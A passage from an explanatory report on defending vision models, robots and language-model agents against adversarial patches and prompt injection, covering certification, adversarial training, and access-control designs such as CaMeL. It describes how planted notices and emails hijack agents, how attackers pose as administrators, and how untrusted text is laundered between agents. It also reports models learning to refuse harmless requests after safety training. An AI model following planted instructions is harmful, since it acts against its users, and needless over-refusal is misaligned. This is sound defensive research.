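The average time per decision rose from 265 to 549 milliseconds. Most decisions were as fast as before, but every 20 steps the defence ran a full search that took almost six seconds. An arm holding a cup can usually wait that long, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about 80 metres in that time. The defence also reduced performance when there was no attack. On long tasks with a plain grey square in view, it cut the arm's success rate from 53% to 28%.

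### Randomised smoothing

Any of these defences may fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead, although only for small changes to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard version in 2019. For an image classifier, it works as follows:

1. Software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
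2. The classifier labels each copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.
3. From the counts, the software makes a cautious estimate of pA, the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and of pB, the probability for the runner-up.
4. It calculates the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the answer, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

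The guarantee works because the noise partly masks the attacker's change. A change of size r shifts the distribution of noisy copies by r, and the old and new distributions overlap heavily if r is small compared with σ. At worst, the change lowers Φ⁻¹(pA) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(pB) by the same amount, so the two become equal when r reaches R.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1. Then R = 0.25 × 2.56, about 0.64. A patch that changes 5,000 pixel values by 0.5 has size 0.5 × √5,000, about 35, which is 55 times R. The guarantee covers a change of that much to only one value. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee covers a change of only 0.0017 to each value, less than half the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

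More noise gives a larger radius, but not nearly enough. Even if 99.9% of the copies received the winning label and 0.1% the runner-up, a radius of 35 would require σ to be above 11, or more than eleven times the full range from black to white. No classifier could recognise anything through that much noise.

This guarantee therefore covers very faint changes, such as slight electrical interference or a nearly invisible edit to an image file. It doesn't cover stickers, and even a small change in lighting usually exceeds the radius. The classifier may still classify the changed image correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. Certifying it against tilted signs or dimmer light would require randomising the tilt or brightness instead of adding noise to each pixel.

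In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) extended randomized smoothing to models that answer in sentences, where there are no fixed labels to count. Their version uses another classifier to compare the answers, and the guarantee requires a limit on how often that classifier is wrong. They also found that 100 to 1,000 times fewer noisy copies would suffice with little loss, which matters for a robot because each copy requires another run of a large model.

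### A guarantee that covers stickers

Another kind of certificate assumes a limit on the area that the attacker can change, rather than on the size of the change. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set of masks, arranged so that wherever a patch up to a certain size appears, at least one mask covers it completely. The software applies one mask to the image and runs the VLA to get an action. It then adds each of the other masks in turn and checks that the action stays nearly the same. If it does, the robot carries out the action. At least one of the masks must have covered the patch, so the action is close to one that the model produced with the patch hidden.

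This guarantee holds whatever the patch contains, so it covers a small written note as well as a pattern. It applies to a sticker, a small sign or a spot of projected light if the whole change fits within the permitted square in each camera's image. It doesn't cover glare across the whole picture, a camera that someone has knocked, or two stickers far apart. A sign can also become too large for the square as the robot approaches it.

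Lu and colleagues certify that the action is consistent, which doesn't guarantee that the task will succeed. For example, a mask might hide the object the robot needs. The threshold they chose for how much variation counts as "nearly the same" may also leave up to half of normal runs uncertified. In simulated patch attacks, one version of OpenVLA completed 94% of tasks, all with a certificate. π0 completed 84%, but only 62% with a certificate.

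The method also needs a lot of computing. With 64 masks, one of the arrangements tested, a certified decision takes at least 66 runs of the model. At the 265 milliseconds per run that Zhu and colleagues measured for OpenVLA, 66 runs in sequence would take more than 17 seconds. Running them in parallel would be faster but require more hardware.

### When the camera and the map disagree

A car can check its camera readings against other sources of information, such as a map. If an attacker puts a sticker on a 50 km/h sign that makes the car's vision model read 80, the map still lists the limit as 50, so the car can detect the conflict and keep to 50.

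The conflict alone doesn't show which source is right. The map may be out of date, or road workers may have put up a temporary sign, and both are surely much more common than attacks. Obeying the lower limit is sensible in this example, but as a general rule it would let anyone slow traffic with a fake 20 sign.

Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, would be little help here because it can detect a flat board on a pole but can't read the number on it. As Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) point out in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, the camera is the only sensor that can read signs, identify lane markings or see the colour of a traffic light. Lidar would be more useful if a patch made the vision model miss a parked van, because the van would still reflect the laser.

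A second camera may share the first one's weakness. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector that compares images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. It could detect interference with a single camera or an intermittent error. But a sticker on a sign can appear in every camera's images, and if the same model processes them all, it may make the same mistake on each image for as long as the sign is in view.

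Chen and colleagues instead run two models on the same image. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. If the first finds ten objects, the second finds eight, and six match in both place and label, then 60% of the first model's objects and 75% of the second's have a match. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these shares, or 0.67. For one pair of models, the score averaged 0.91 on normal images and 0.1 or less when an attack targeted one model.

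The best pairs separated attacked from normal images almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. These were pairs of similar models, which is surprising because an attack on one usually affected the other too. But the two models then made different mistakes, which the detector could recognize. An attack designed to make their mistakes agree reduced the AUC only to 0.95, but it also left both models almost unable to find objects correctly. A car could therefore detect that its vision had failed, but it could not identify what was in the road.

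The hospital robot could use similar checks. If a patterned sticker made the door of Station 101 look like the door of Station 103, the robot's position on the building map would not match the door its camera appeared to show. The notice redirecting deliveries would still pass these checks, because the camera reads it correctly.

### Tests on hardware

Three of these defences have also had small tests on real machines:

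| Test | Without the defence | With the defence | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robot arm | 5 of 20 tasks completed | 16 of 20 completed, all 20 attacks detected | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lu and colleagues, robot arm | 4 of 10 tasks completed | 6 of 10 completed, 3 with a certificate | Not reported | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues, test car and one altered stop sign | One model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres | Attack detected | Not reported | "Real-time", no figure |

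Wang and colleagues' improvement is too large to be luck. The arm completed 19 of 20 tasks when there was no patch. A detector that catches 20 of 20 attacks could still have a true detection rate as low as 86%. Lu and colleagues' gain of two tasks in ten could easily be chance. In Chen and colleagues' test, the software only logged its alert, so the car did not respond.

Zheng and colleagues captured 540 frames of printed patches with a phone and found that patch defences did worst when the patch faced the camera at an angle of less than 30 degrees. A robot driving straight towards a sign would view it at such an angle. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested four image classifiers on four photographs of a real 35 mph sign with printed strips on it. They classified the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and in 12 after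 special training. But the farthest photograph was taken from only 4.6 metres, which a car at 35 mph covers in 0.3 seconds.

Manufacturers could measure the missing false alarm rates and delays during a robot's ordinary rounds, without any attacker.

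## Can a model be trained to resist?

Besides using filters and detectors to keep hostile inputs away from a model, developers can retrain the model to carry on with the user's task even when it reads planted text. This usually adds no software to the running robot, and it may stop attacks that a filter misses. But training only changes how likely a model is to give each answer, and it can make the model worse at its job.

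### Ranking the sources

An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of a model's instructions to determine which instruction it should follow when two conflict. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) rank the developer's system message first, the user's messages second, and tool outputs, such as web pages, last.

The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. A car dealer's chatbot should comply if a user asks it to speak Spanish, since that fits the developer's purpose, but not if the user orders it to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues generated training examples of both kinds. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, put the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.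 For conflicting instructions, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo this way improved its defence against system message extraction by 63% and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training included no jailbreaks. It also made the model sometimes ignore or refuse harmless requests.

For web pages, the training used a simpler rule, which was to ignore every instruction found there. That suits a search assistant, but the hospital robot should pay attention to a sign about a wet floor. The notice about Station 103 may contain no instruction, only a factual claim such as "Station 101 is closed", and a ranking of instructions doesn't help the robot decide whether to believe it.

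Later work has made the ranking more reliable and more detailed. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They warn that a model can learn to refuse too much as a shortcut to a good score. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on five ranks and bases the penalty for a violation on how serious it is.

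### Preferring the right answer

StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts the instruction and the data in separate slots and trains the model to obey only the first. The slots look like those of a parameterised query, but only the model's training keeps the data from acting as a command. As Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) explain in *SecAlign*, StruQ minimises the loss

L = −log p(y_w | x)

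where x is an input with a planted instruction and y_w is the answer that does the user's task. The loss falls as that answer becomes more likely. This works well for an image classifier with a few labels, because making one label more likely makes the others less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that raising the probability of the right one may hardly affect the hijacked one.

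SecAlign therefore includes the hijacked answer, y_l, in the loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here π_θ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, usually 0.1. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the right answer much more than the probability of the hijacked one. Comparing both probabilities with the frozen copy's discourages the model from drifting too far from its old behaviour.

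*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example. The user asks for a recipe for the dish named in the data, which contains the word "omelette" followed by a planted question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected one is a short history of yoga.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the recipe by 5 and lowers that of the yoga answer by 25. The expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 3, and the loss falls to 0.05. If only the recipe's probability had changed, the loss would still be 0.47. (A drop of 25 sounds huge, but in an answer of 100 tokens it makes each token only about 22% less likely.)

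A program builds these pairs, so nobody has to label them by hand. It combines two ordinary questions and uses the correct answer to the planted one as the answer to avoid.

On Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the strongest attacks succeeded 97% of the time without a defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. SecAlign did not change the model's score on a test of general helpfulness.

That test did not involve agents. *Meta-SecAlign*, by several of the same researchers, applied SecAlign to a 70-billion-parameter model and also tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The share of harmless tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. One reason was that SecAlign always put the hostile instruction at the end of the data during training, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent's input, that may be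 the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned nothing.

The researchers fixed this by moving about half of the planted instructions to the beginning and training on the model's own answers instead of an older model's. With only one of these changes, the model completed 15.5% of tasks. With both, it completed 84.5%, more than before any defence was added. The researchers can't fully explain the gain, and three other models lost one or two percentage points. Static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7%.

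After training, the model correctly rephrased sentences that were themselves instructions 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8%, so it had learned to do more than skip commands. On a separate test, an attacker with access to the weights still succeeded in 47.1% of cases, down from 98.1%.

### Training against an automated attacker

The planted instructions in SecAlign's training are simple, and a real attacker will try cleverer ones. In adversarial training, developers use an automated attacker to find inputs that the model fails to resist, then train the model on them.

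Shi and colleagues describe how Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist prompt injection. They first wrote varied conversations in which the model used tools and handled private data. Their automated attackers then generated thousands of planted texts that got an earlier model to leak the data. To get a safe answer to each, they added a strong warning to the prompt and kept the responses that did the user's task without leaking anything. They fine-tuned the model on these answers and added reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an example to copy.

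They tested the new model with three attack methods on an email task and a calendar task, adapting the attacks to it. The average success rate across the six combinations fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5. Attacks made of random-looking tokens almost stopped working. Attacks in ordinary language remained more effective, and one method still succeeded 94.6% of the time on the calendar task, which the training data had not covered.

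For that method and task, a warning in the prompt reduced data leaks more than the training did. With the warning, Gemini 2.0 leaked data in 10.8% of cases and Gemini 2.5 in 6.2%. But the warning was an instruction not to reveal private information, so it could hinder a user who wanted to share some.

Google saw no noticeable loss of general ability and cites Gemini 2.5's high score on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers. That score is weak evidence about agents, as SecAlign's results show.

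*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains an attacker model and defender models together, a method called self-play. In each round, the attacker receives a goal and one place to plant its text, such as a search result or an email. It can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works within the rules, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new attacks.

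Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models. OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also tested GPT-5.6 on whole types of task left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best one. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 directly and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts.

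The gains were larger for direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the main version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77% of its indirect ones. Wallace and colleagues also say they measured how often the model refused harmless requests, but their main results don't include the figure.

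### What happens when the attacker adapts

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven defences, including Meta-SecAlign, spotlighting and several detectors, by the highest success rate that any attack achieved against each. On one small model, Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones.

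Adaptation may not explain the whole difference. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones cost too much to run on all of them, so the researchers used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable. Some of the difference could come from that choice, and running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would have shown how much.

A second study, *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026), avoids this problem by comparing two ways of training the same models on the same data. The data are pairs of prompts, one clean and one with a planted instruction. One method trains the model to write the same output for both. If the model reasons at length before it answers, this means training on hundreds or thousands of tokens per example.

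Activation consistency training instead works on the model's internal state just before it starts to write. It minimises

L = Σ ‖h(attacked prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the list of internal activations in the model being trained and h₀ is the same list in the original model. The sum covers every layer and the last few tokens, typically about six, which are the same in both prompts. If the two states match, the model should go on to answer as though the planted text were not there.

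Whether training on outputs or on activations worked better depended on the attacker. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, one set of fixed attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time after training on outputs and 29.6% after training on activations. An attacker that learned from each attempt succeeded 57.4% of the time after training on outputs and 37.0% after training on activations. A developer who ran only the fixed tests would therefore have chosen the wrong method for an adaptive attacker. Neither method worked well on a small Gemma model, and none of these injection tests involved an agent.

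### More attacks, less protection

In a later study, *PIPETTE* (2026), He and colleagues tested whether collecting more attacks would close the gaps that adaptive attackers find in the training. They used two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

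The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both. The worst attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%. The study compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that training made the agent easier to hijack than no training.

The percentages make the evidence for this result look stronger than it is. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the difference is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 tasks chosen because they were known weak spots. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in ten. The larger collection also did worse in two of three further comparisons, which used another model or training method, but only by one or two tasks each time.

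The explanation is still plausible. An attack generator is rewarded when its attacks succeed, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can repeat the trick on every task. Both generators had measures to encourage variety, but these rewarded differences in wording. RL-Hammer, for example, changed capital letters or added irrelevant text while keeping the same trick. Training a model on many rewordings of one trick mostly teaches it to resist that trick.

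To measure how varied the attack methods were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained a separate set of attacks. The score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.2 on Qwen3-4B, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving after the first two checks.

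The study's own generator earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a strategy that isn't on the list. Its list reached about 0.6. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299, and among models trained the same way, the one trained on these attacks did best, with a worst rate of 20.0%. So volume did no harm when the attacks were varied. This collection was both larger and more varied than the others, so the study can't fully separate the effects of volume and variety, but PISmith's result suggests that volume alone is not enough.

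The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether its next action serves a goal the user authorised. Under the second check, a document may supply information for the user's goal but may not create a new goal. This is close to the rule that the hospital robot lacked, but the model has only learned to apply it and might not do so every time.

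These checks seem to preserve more of the model's usefulness. Training Llama 3.1 8B to copy safe answers to RL-Hammer's attacks cut the share of harmless tasks it completed from 40.2% to 15.5%. With the PIPETTE training, it completed 41.2%. Attackers allowed about 250 tries per task had their highest success rate among three models on GPT-OSS-20B, at 10%, compared with 92.5% before the training. But the attacks came from a small 4-billion-parameter model using general instructions, so a stronger attacker who targeted PIPETTE specifically might do better.

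### Robots that produce movements

All of this training assumes a model that writes text, for which a safe answer is easy to specify, but a VLA produces movements. If a robot arm sees a sign with an instruction to pick up the wrong cup, developers can still build a preference pair, with a movement towards the right cup as the preferred answer. A patterned patch may only push the arm slightly to one side, so there is no sentence to refuse and no single movement is clearly wrong. Refusing can also be dangerous, because an arm holding a hot pan has to put it somewhere.

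Small errors matter because they add up. If a patch shifts each movement by one millimetre in the same direction and the robot doesn't correct for it, the arm is five centimetres off after 50 movements, enough to miss a cup. A test that scored each movement separately would find only one-millimetre errors, so robust training has to be judged on whole tasks.

That makes the training harder too. He and colleagues describe two problems with training text agents for long tasks. A model that learns by copying recorded examples of good behaviour gets no feedback once it strays from them. If it is instead graded pass or fail only at the end, the grade doesn't show which step went wrong. A robot that makes hundreds of movements per task would presumably have both problems, and mistakes made while training on real hardware could break something.

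One way around this is to train the model's perception instead of its actions. Xu and colleagues' patch defence does this, much as activation consistency training does for text. The patch defence worked much less well on long tasks, which is consistent with errors accumulating, but long tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

Training on text may not protect a robot's planner, because the planner reads signs through a camera. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training with images than with text. *Meta-SecAlign* lists injection through images as an unsolved problem and cites such an attack that worked on one of its models.

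### Is a cure possible?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the weakness structural, so developers can reduce it but may never remove it. OpenAI took a similar position in December 2025. Shi and colleagues go further and say there is an academic consensus that training alone can't fully solve the problem. More optimistic observers point to how quickly attack success rates have fallen.

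The structural argument explains why nobody can offer a guarantee, but the experiments behind it don't prove that every future model must be vulnerable. The 94.6% success rate against Gemini 2.5 shows only that one model was. The consensus that Shi and colleagues mention comes from work on adversarial examples and may not hold for language models. In 2024, the SecAlign researchers took their results as a hint that language models might be easier to secure than image classifiers. *Meta-SecAlign*, which several of them co-wrote, says that the problem is not solved.

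Attack success rates have fallen, some of them sharply. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, which invented many attacks of this type. Google's results show how much such comparisons can overstate a model's resistance. When Shi and colleagues reused attacks built for Gemini 2.0 against Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell by four fifths, from 92% to 18%. With attacks adapted to Gemini 2.5, it fell by only about half.

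The training also did not clearly make attacks require more queries to find. The most successful calendar attack took 2,160 queries to build against Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 against Gemini 2.0. Gemini 2.5 dates from 2025, and measuring how many queries an attack takes against the newest models would be more informative than another low success rate on a fixed benchmark.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the success rate of attacks can keep falling without reaching zero. Suppose each new model cut that rate by two thirds, starting from 1% per exposure. After five models it would be about 0.004%. If someone posted a hostile notice on enough walls that robots passed it 20,000 times a day, it would still work nearly once a day on average. That may be tolerable if the robot misdirects a parcel, but not if it misdirects medicine. OpenAI's researchers seem to hold both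 views, since the GPT-Red paper reports steep improvement and also calls robustness "far from solved".

Even a model that never confused data with instructions could be deceived. In one test, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to 50 cents. A person who received the same message might have believed it too. Likewise, training can make the hospital robot more suspicious, but it can't reveal who put up the notice.

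## How can access control limit what a hijacked model can do?

Training only makes a model less likely to follow planted text, so engineers also need to limit what the model can do if it follows that text anyway. Access control sets this limit with ordinary software outside the model that checks whether the machine may carry out an action. Nothing written on a sign can change that software's rules. The hard part is writing permissions narrow enough to keep the hospital robot away from Station 103 but still let it do its job.

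### Why a role is not enough

David C compares prompt injection to a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Suppose the hospital robot carries an electronic badge that opens the corridor doors. A stranger without a badge could put up a note that sends the robot through one of those doors, and the lock would be working correctly when it opened, because the badge is genuine.

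Many organisations use role-based access control, in which an administrator gives permissions to roles such as nurse or pharmacist and then assigns each person or machine to a role. This blocks outsiders, but it doesn't stop a confused deputy. When the robot tries to open a door, the software checks the robot's role, which is the same whether the instruction came from the operator or from a note on the wall.

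The risk is greater when an agent works under its user's login. If a pharmacist's software assistant has all of the pharmacist's permissions, an email that hijacks the assistant can change a dose limit. Giving the agent a role of its own removes that power, but the role still has to cover every job the agent might do. A simplified set of permissions for a hospital might look like this:

| Who | Read a sensor | Move the robot | Open a door | Change a dose limit |
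|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery robot, by role | Yes | Anywhere on the floor | Any door on the floor | No |
| Delivery robot, on this delivery | Obstacle sensors, no video recording | Public corridor from Desk A to Station 101, until 14:30 | Doors on that route, while carrying the package | No |

The robot's role allows a trip to Station 103 because the robot delivers there on other days. The last row rules out the trip because it narrows the role by task, time and place. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs for its current job.

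*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends this principle because it reduces the damage a compromised agent can do. Some developers already let users grant one-time access to sensitive information. The brief also discusses granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, but this is awkward for recurring jobs, which are a large part of agents' usefulness.

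Permissions can only be this narrow if the request is specific. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted requests to software agents by how much they left open. Some specified everything, such as a request to change the user's address to the one given. Others named the action, such as paying a bill, but left the details in a file. The most open requests let outside content choose the action, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. Against an undefended GPT-4o-mini, a standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time on the most open requests, compared with about 64% and 43% on the other two kinds. If staff told a robot to do whatever the ward's whiteboard listed, its permissions would have to cover anything that might appear there, including jobs a visitor had added.

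### The Rule of Two

Engineers can also restrict which powers a single agent combines. The Frontier Model Forum brief describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An email agent with all three can read a stranger's message, search the inbox as the message instructs and send the results to the stranger. This attack fails if the agent lacks any one of the three. For example, engineers could let the agent send mail only to approved addresses.

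Meta's Rule of Two, published in 2025, extends the idea from communication to actions. Under the rule, an agent working without supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. If a job needs all three, the agent's actions should require a person's approval or some other reliable check.

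The hospital robot reads notices, carries medicine through locked doors and moves, so it has all three properties, and it needs them to do its job. For this robot, the rule therefore amounts to advice to add supervision. A warehouse arm that reads labels and lifts boxes may have only two of the properties, depending on whether the arm itself counts as a sensitive system, yet it could still injure someone. The rule is better suited to preventing data theft, where removing one property often leaves a useful product.

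### Planning before reading

If an agent has to read untrusted text and also act, designers can divide the work between two models. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that can use tools and a quarantined model that can't. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and stores its answer under a label, such as "email summary 1". The privileged model can tell the software to display email summary 1, but it never sees the contents, so instructions in the email can't reach it.

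Google DeepMind researchers found a gap in the pattern, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in some meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there, even though the plan it follows is the one the user wanted.

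The same researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close this gap. If the user asks it to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the reminder to that address.
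2. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so its tag marks it as untrusted.
3. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the software asks the user.

The privileged model finishes planning before any other part of the system reads the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. A second protection, the policies on tagged values, covers attacks like the one on Bob's address.

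A delivery robot's program in this style might be:

```
notice = read_notice()
affected = quarantined_model("Is this about Station 101?", notice, yes_or_no)
if affected:
    ask_operator(notice)
else:
    deliver(package, "Station 101")
```

A hostile notice can change the answer from no to yes, which would make the robot stop and ask, but it can't add a line that sends the package to Station 103. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the notice's remaining influence over the answer "branch steering". Restricting the quarantined model to a yes or no helps for the same reason that typed fields help in a filter. Willison describes a similar pattern, in which separate sub-agents each read one file and report only whether it is a relevant invoice.

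### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of software agents doing office, banking, chat and travel tasks. In each team, one agent took the user's request and delegated parts of it to the others. They compared teams with no CaMeL, teams in which every agent ran its own CaMeL, and teams with an extended version that also controls messages between agents. Each figure is the share of 949 attacked tasks in which the attacker succeeded:

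| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the reduction. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test can't show any benefit from adding it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might well succeed. CaMeL's main advantage is that its fixed plan should hold against those attacks too, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising them. The researchers left the policies on tagged values off, so the figures measure the fixed plan alone.

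The agents were tested on 112 tasks from a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment, such as working out which sensors on a chiller could show that its compressor was overheating. Running CaMeL in each agent cut the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extended version cut it by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

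Most of the failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but CaMeL can follow only the branches the planner included in advance. In a related failure, when a sub-agent couldn't find readings for the machine or dates in its instructions, it sometimes returned readings for a similar machine or nearby dates, and the program carried on as if they were correct. This happened without any attacker and could be dangerous in a factory.

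In an independent comparison of ten defences on five models, Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the models. Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points. Attacks adapted to Progent succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% without a defence. ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from, also reduced task completion by at most seven points, although several of the researchers who ran the comparison had developed it.

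These defences also worked well on open-ended requests, where filters did badly. For many of these requests, Progent allowed only tools that read information, so a hijacked agent had no harmful tools to use. This restriction presumably also kept the agent from completing some of the requests.

CaMeL also needs someone to write and update its policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he has not fully figured out Amazon's cloud permissions system and is nervous about any design that requires ordinary users to think about such rules.

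### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in the team tests all used the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate it with three agents, each running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asks for some job applications to be summarized and the summary sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent reads the applications from a database where an attacker has planted an instruction. The coordinating agent never shows this text to its own planner, but it puts the summary into a message that tells a third agent what to send. The third agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the attacker's instruction and adds a step that emails the applications to an outsider.

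Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because the text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They also prove that whenever an agent can read untrusted data and use it in an instruction to another agent, the second agent's plan depends on untrusted data, however well each agent protects itself.

Their extended version splits each message into two parts. The first is the instruction, which is all the receiving agent's planner sees and must not contain anything that came from a tool. The second holds everything else as labelled values that the planner can refer to but can't read. The interpreter enforces this, but like the original CaMeL, it can miss indirect ways for untrusted data to affect a value. The security proof also covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes instructions from one other agent, so it doesn't apply to robots that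 message each other directly or share a memory.

### A signed mission for the hospital robot

A fixed program also works less well for robots than for office software. Nobody can list in advance every trolley a robot might have to steer around, so the planner has to keep checking the robot's surroundings. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore let the model in AuthGuard-R plan freely, and fix the limits of the job instead of its steps.

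Before the robot sets off, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits, the expiry time and the approvals that risky actions need. A language model may draft the mission, but fixed rules check the draft and the operator has to confirm it. If the request is just to take the package "to the office", the software must prompt the operator to specify which package and which office. The operator then signs the mission with a cryptographic key, so any later change invalidates the signature.

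The system also gives every piece of information a provenance label that records where it entered. The possible sources are the operator, a supervisor, a trusted sensor, the camera, the microphone, a retrieved document, memory and the model itself. A label doesn't show whether the information is true. It determines which fields that information may change:

| Information | Who or what may set it |
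|---|---|
| Destination, package, permission to record, number of approvals | Operator or supervisor |
| Robot's position, presence of obstacles | Trusted sensors |
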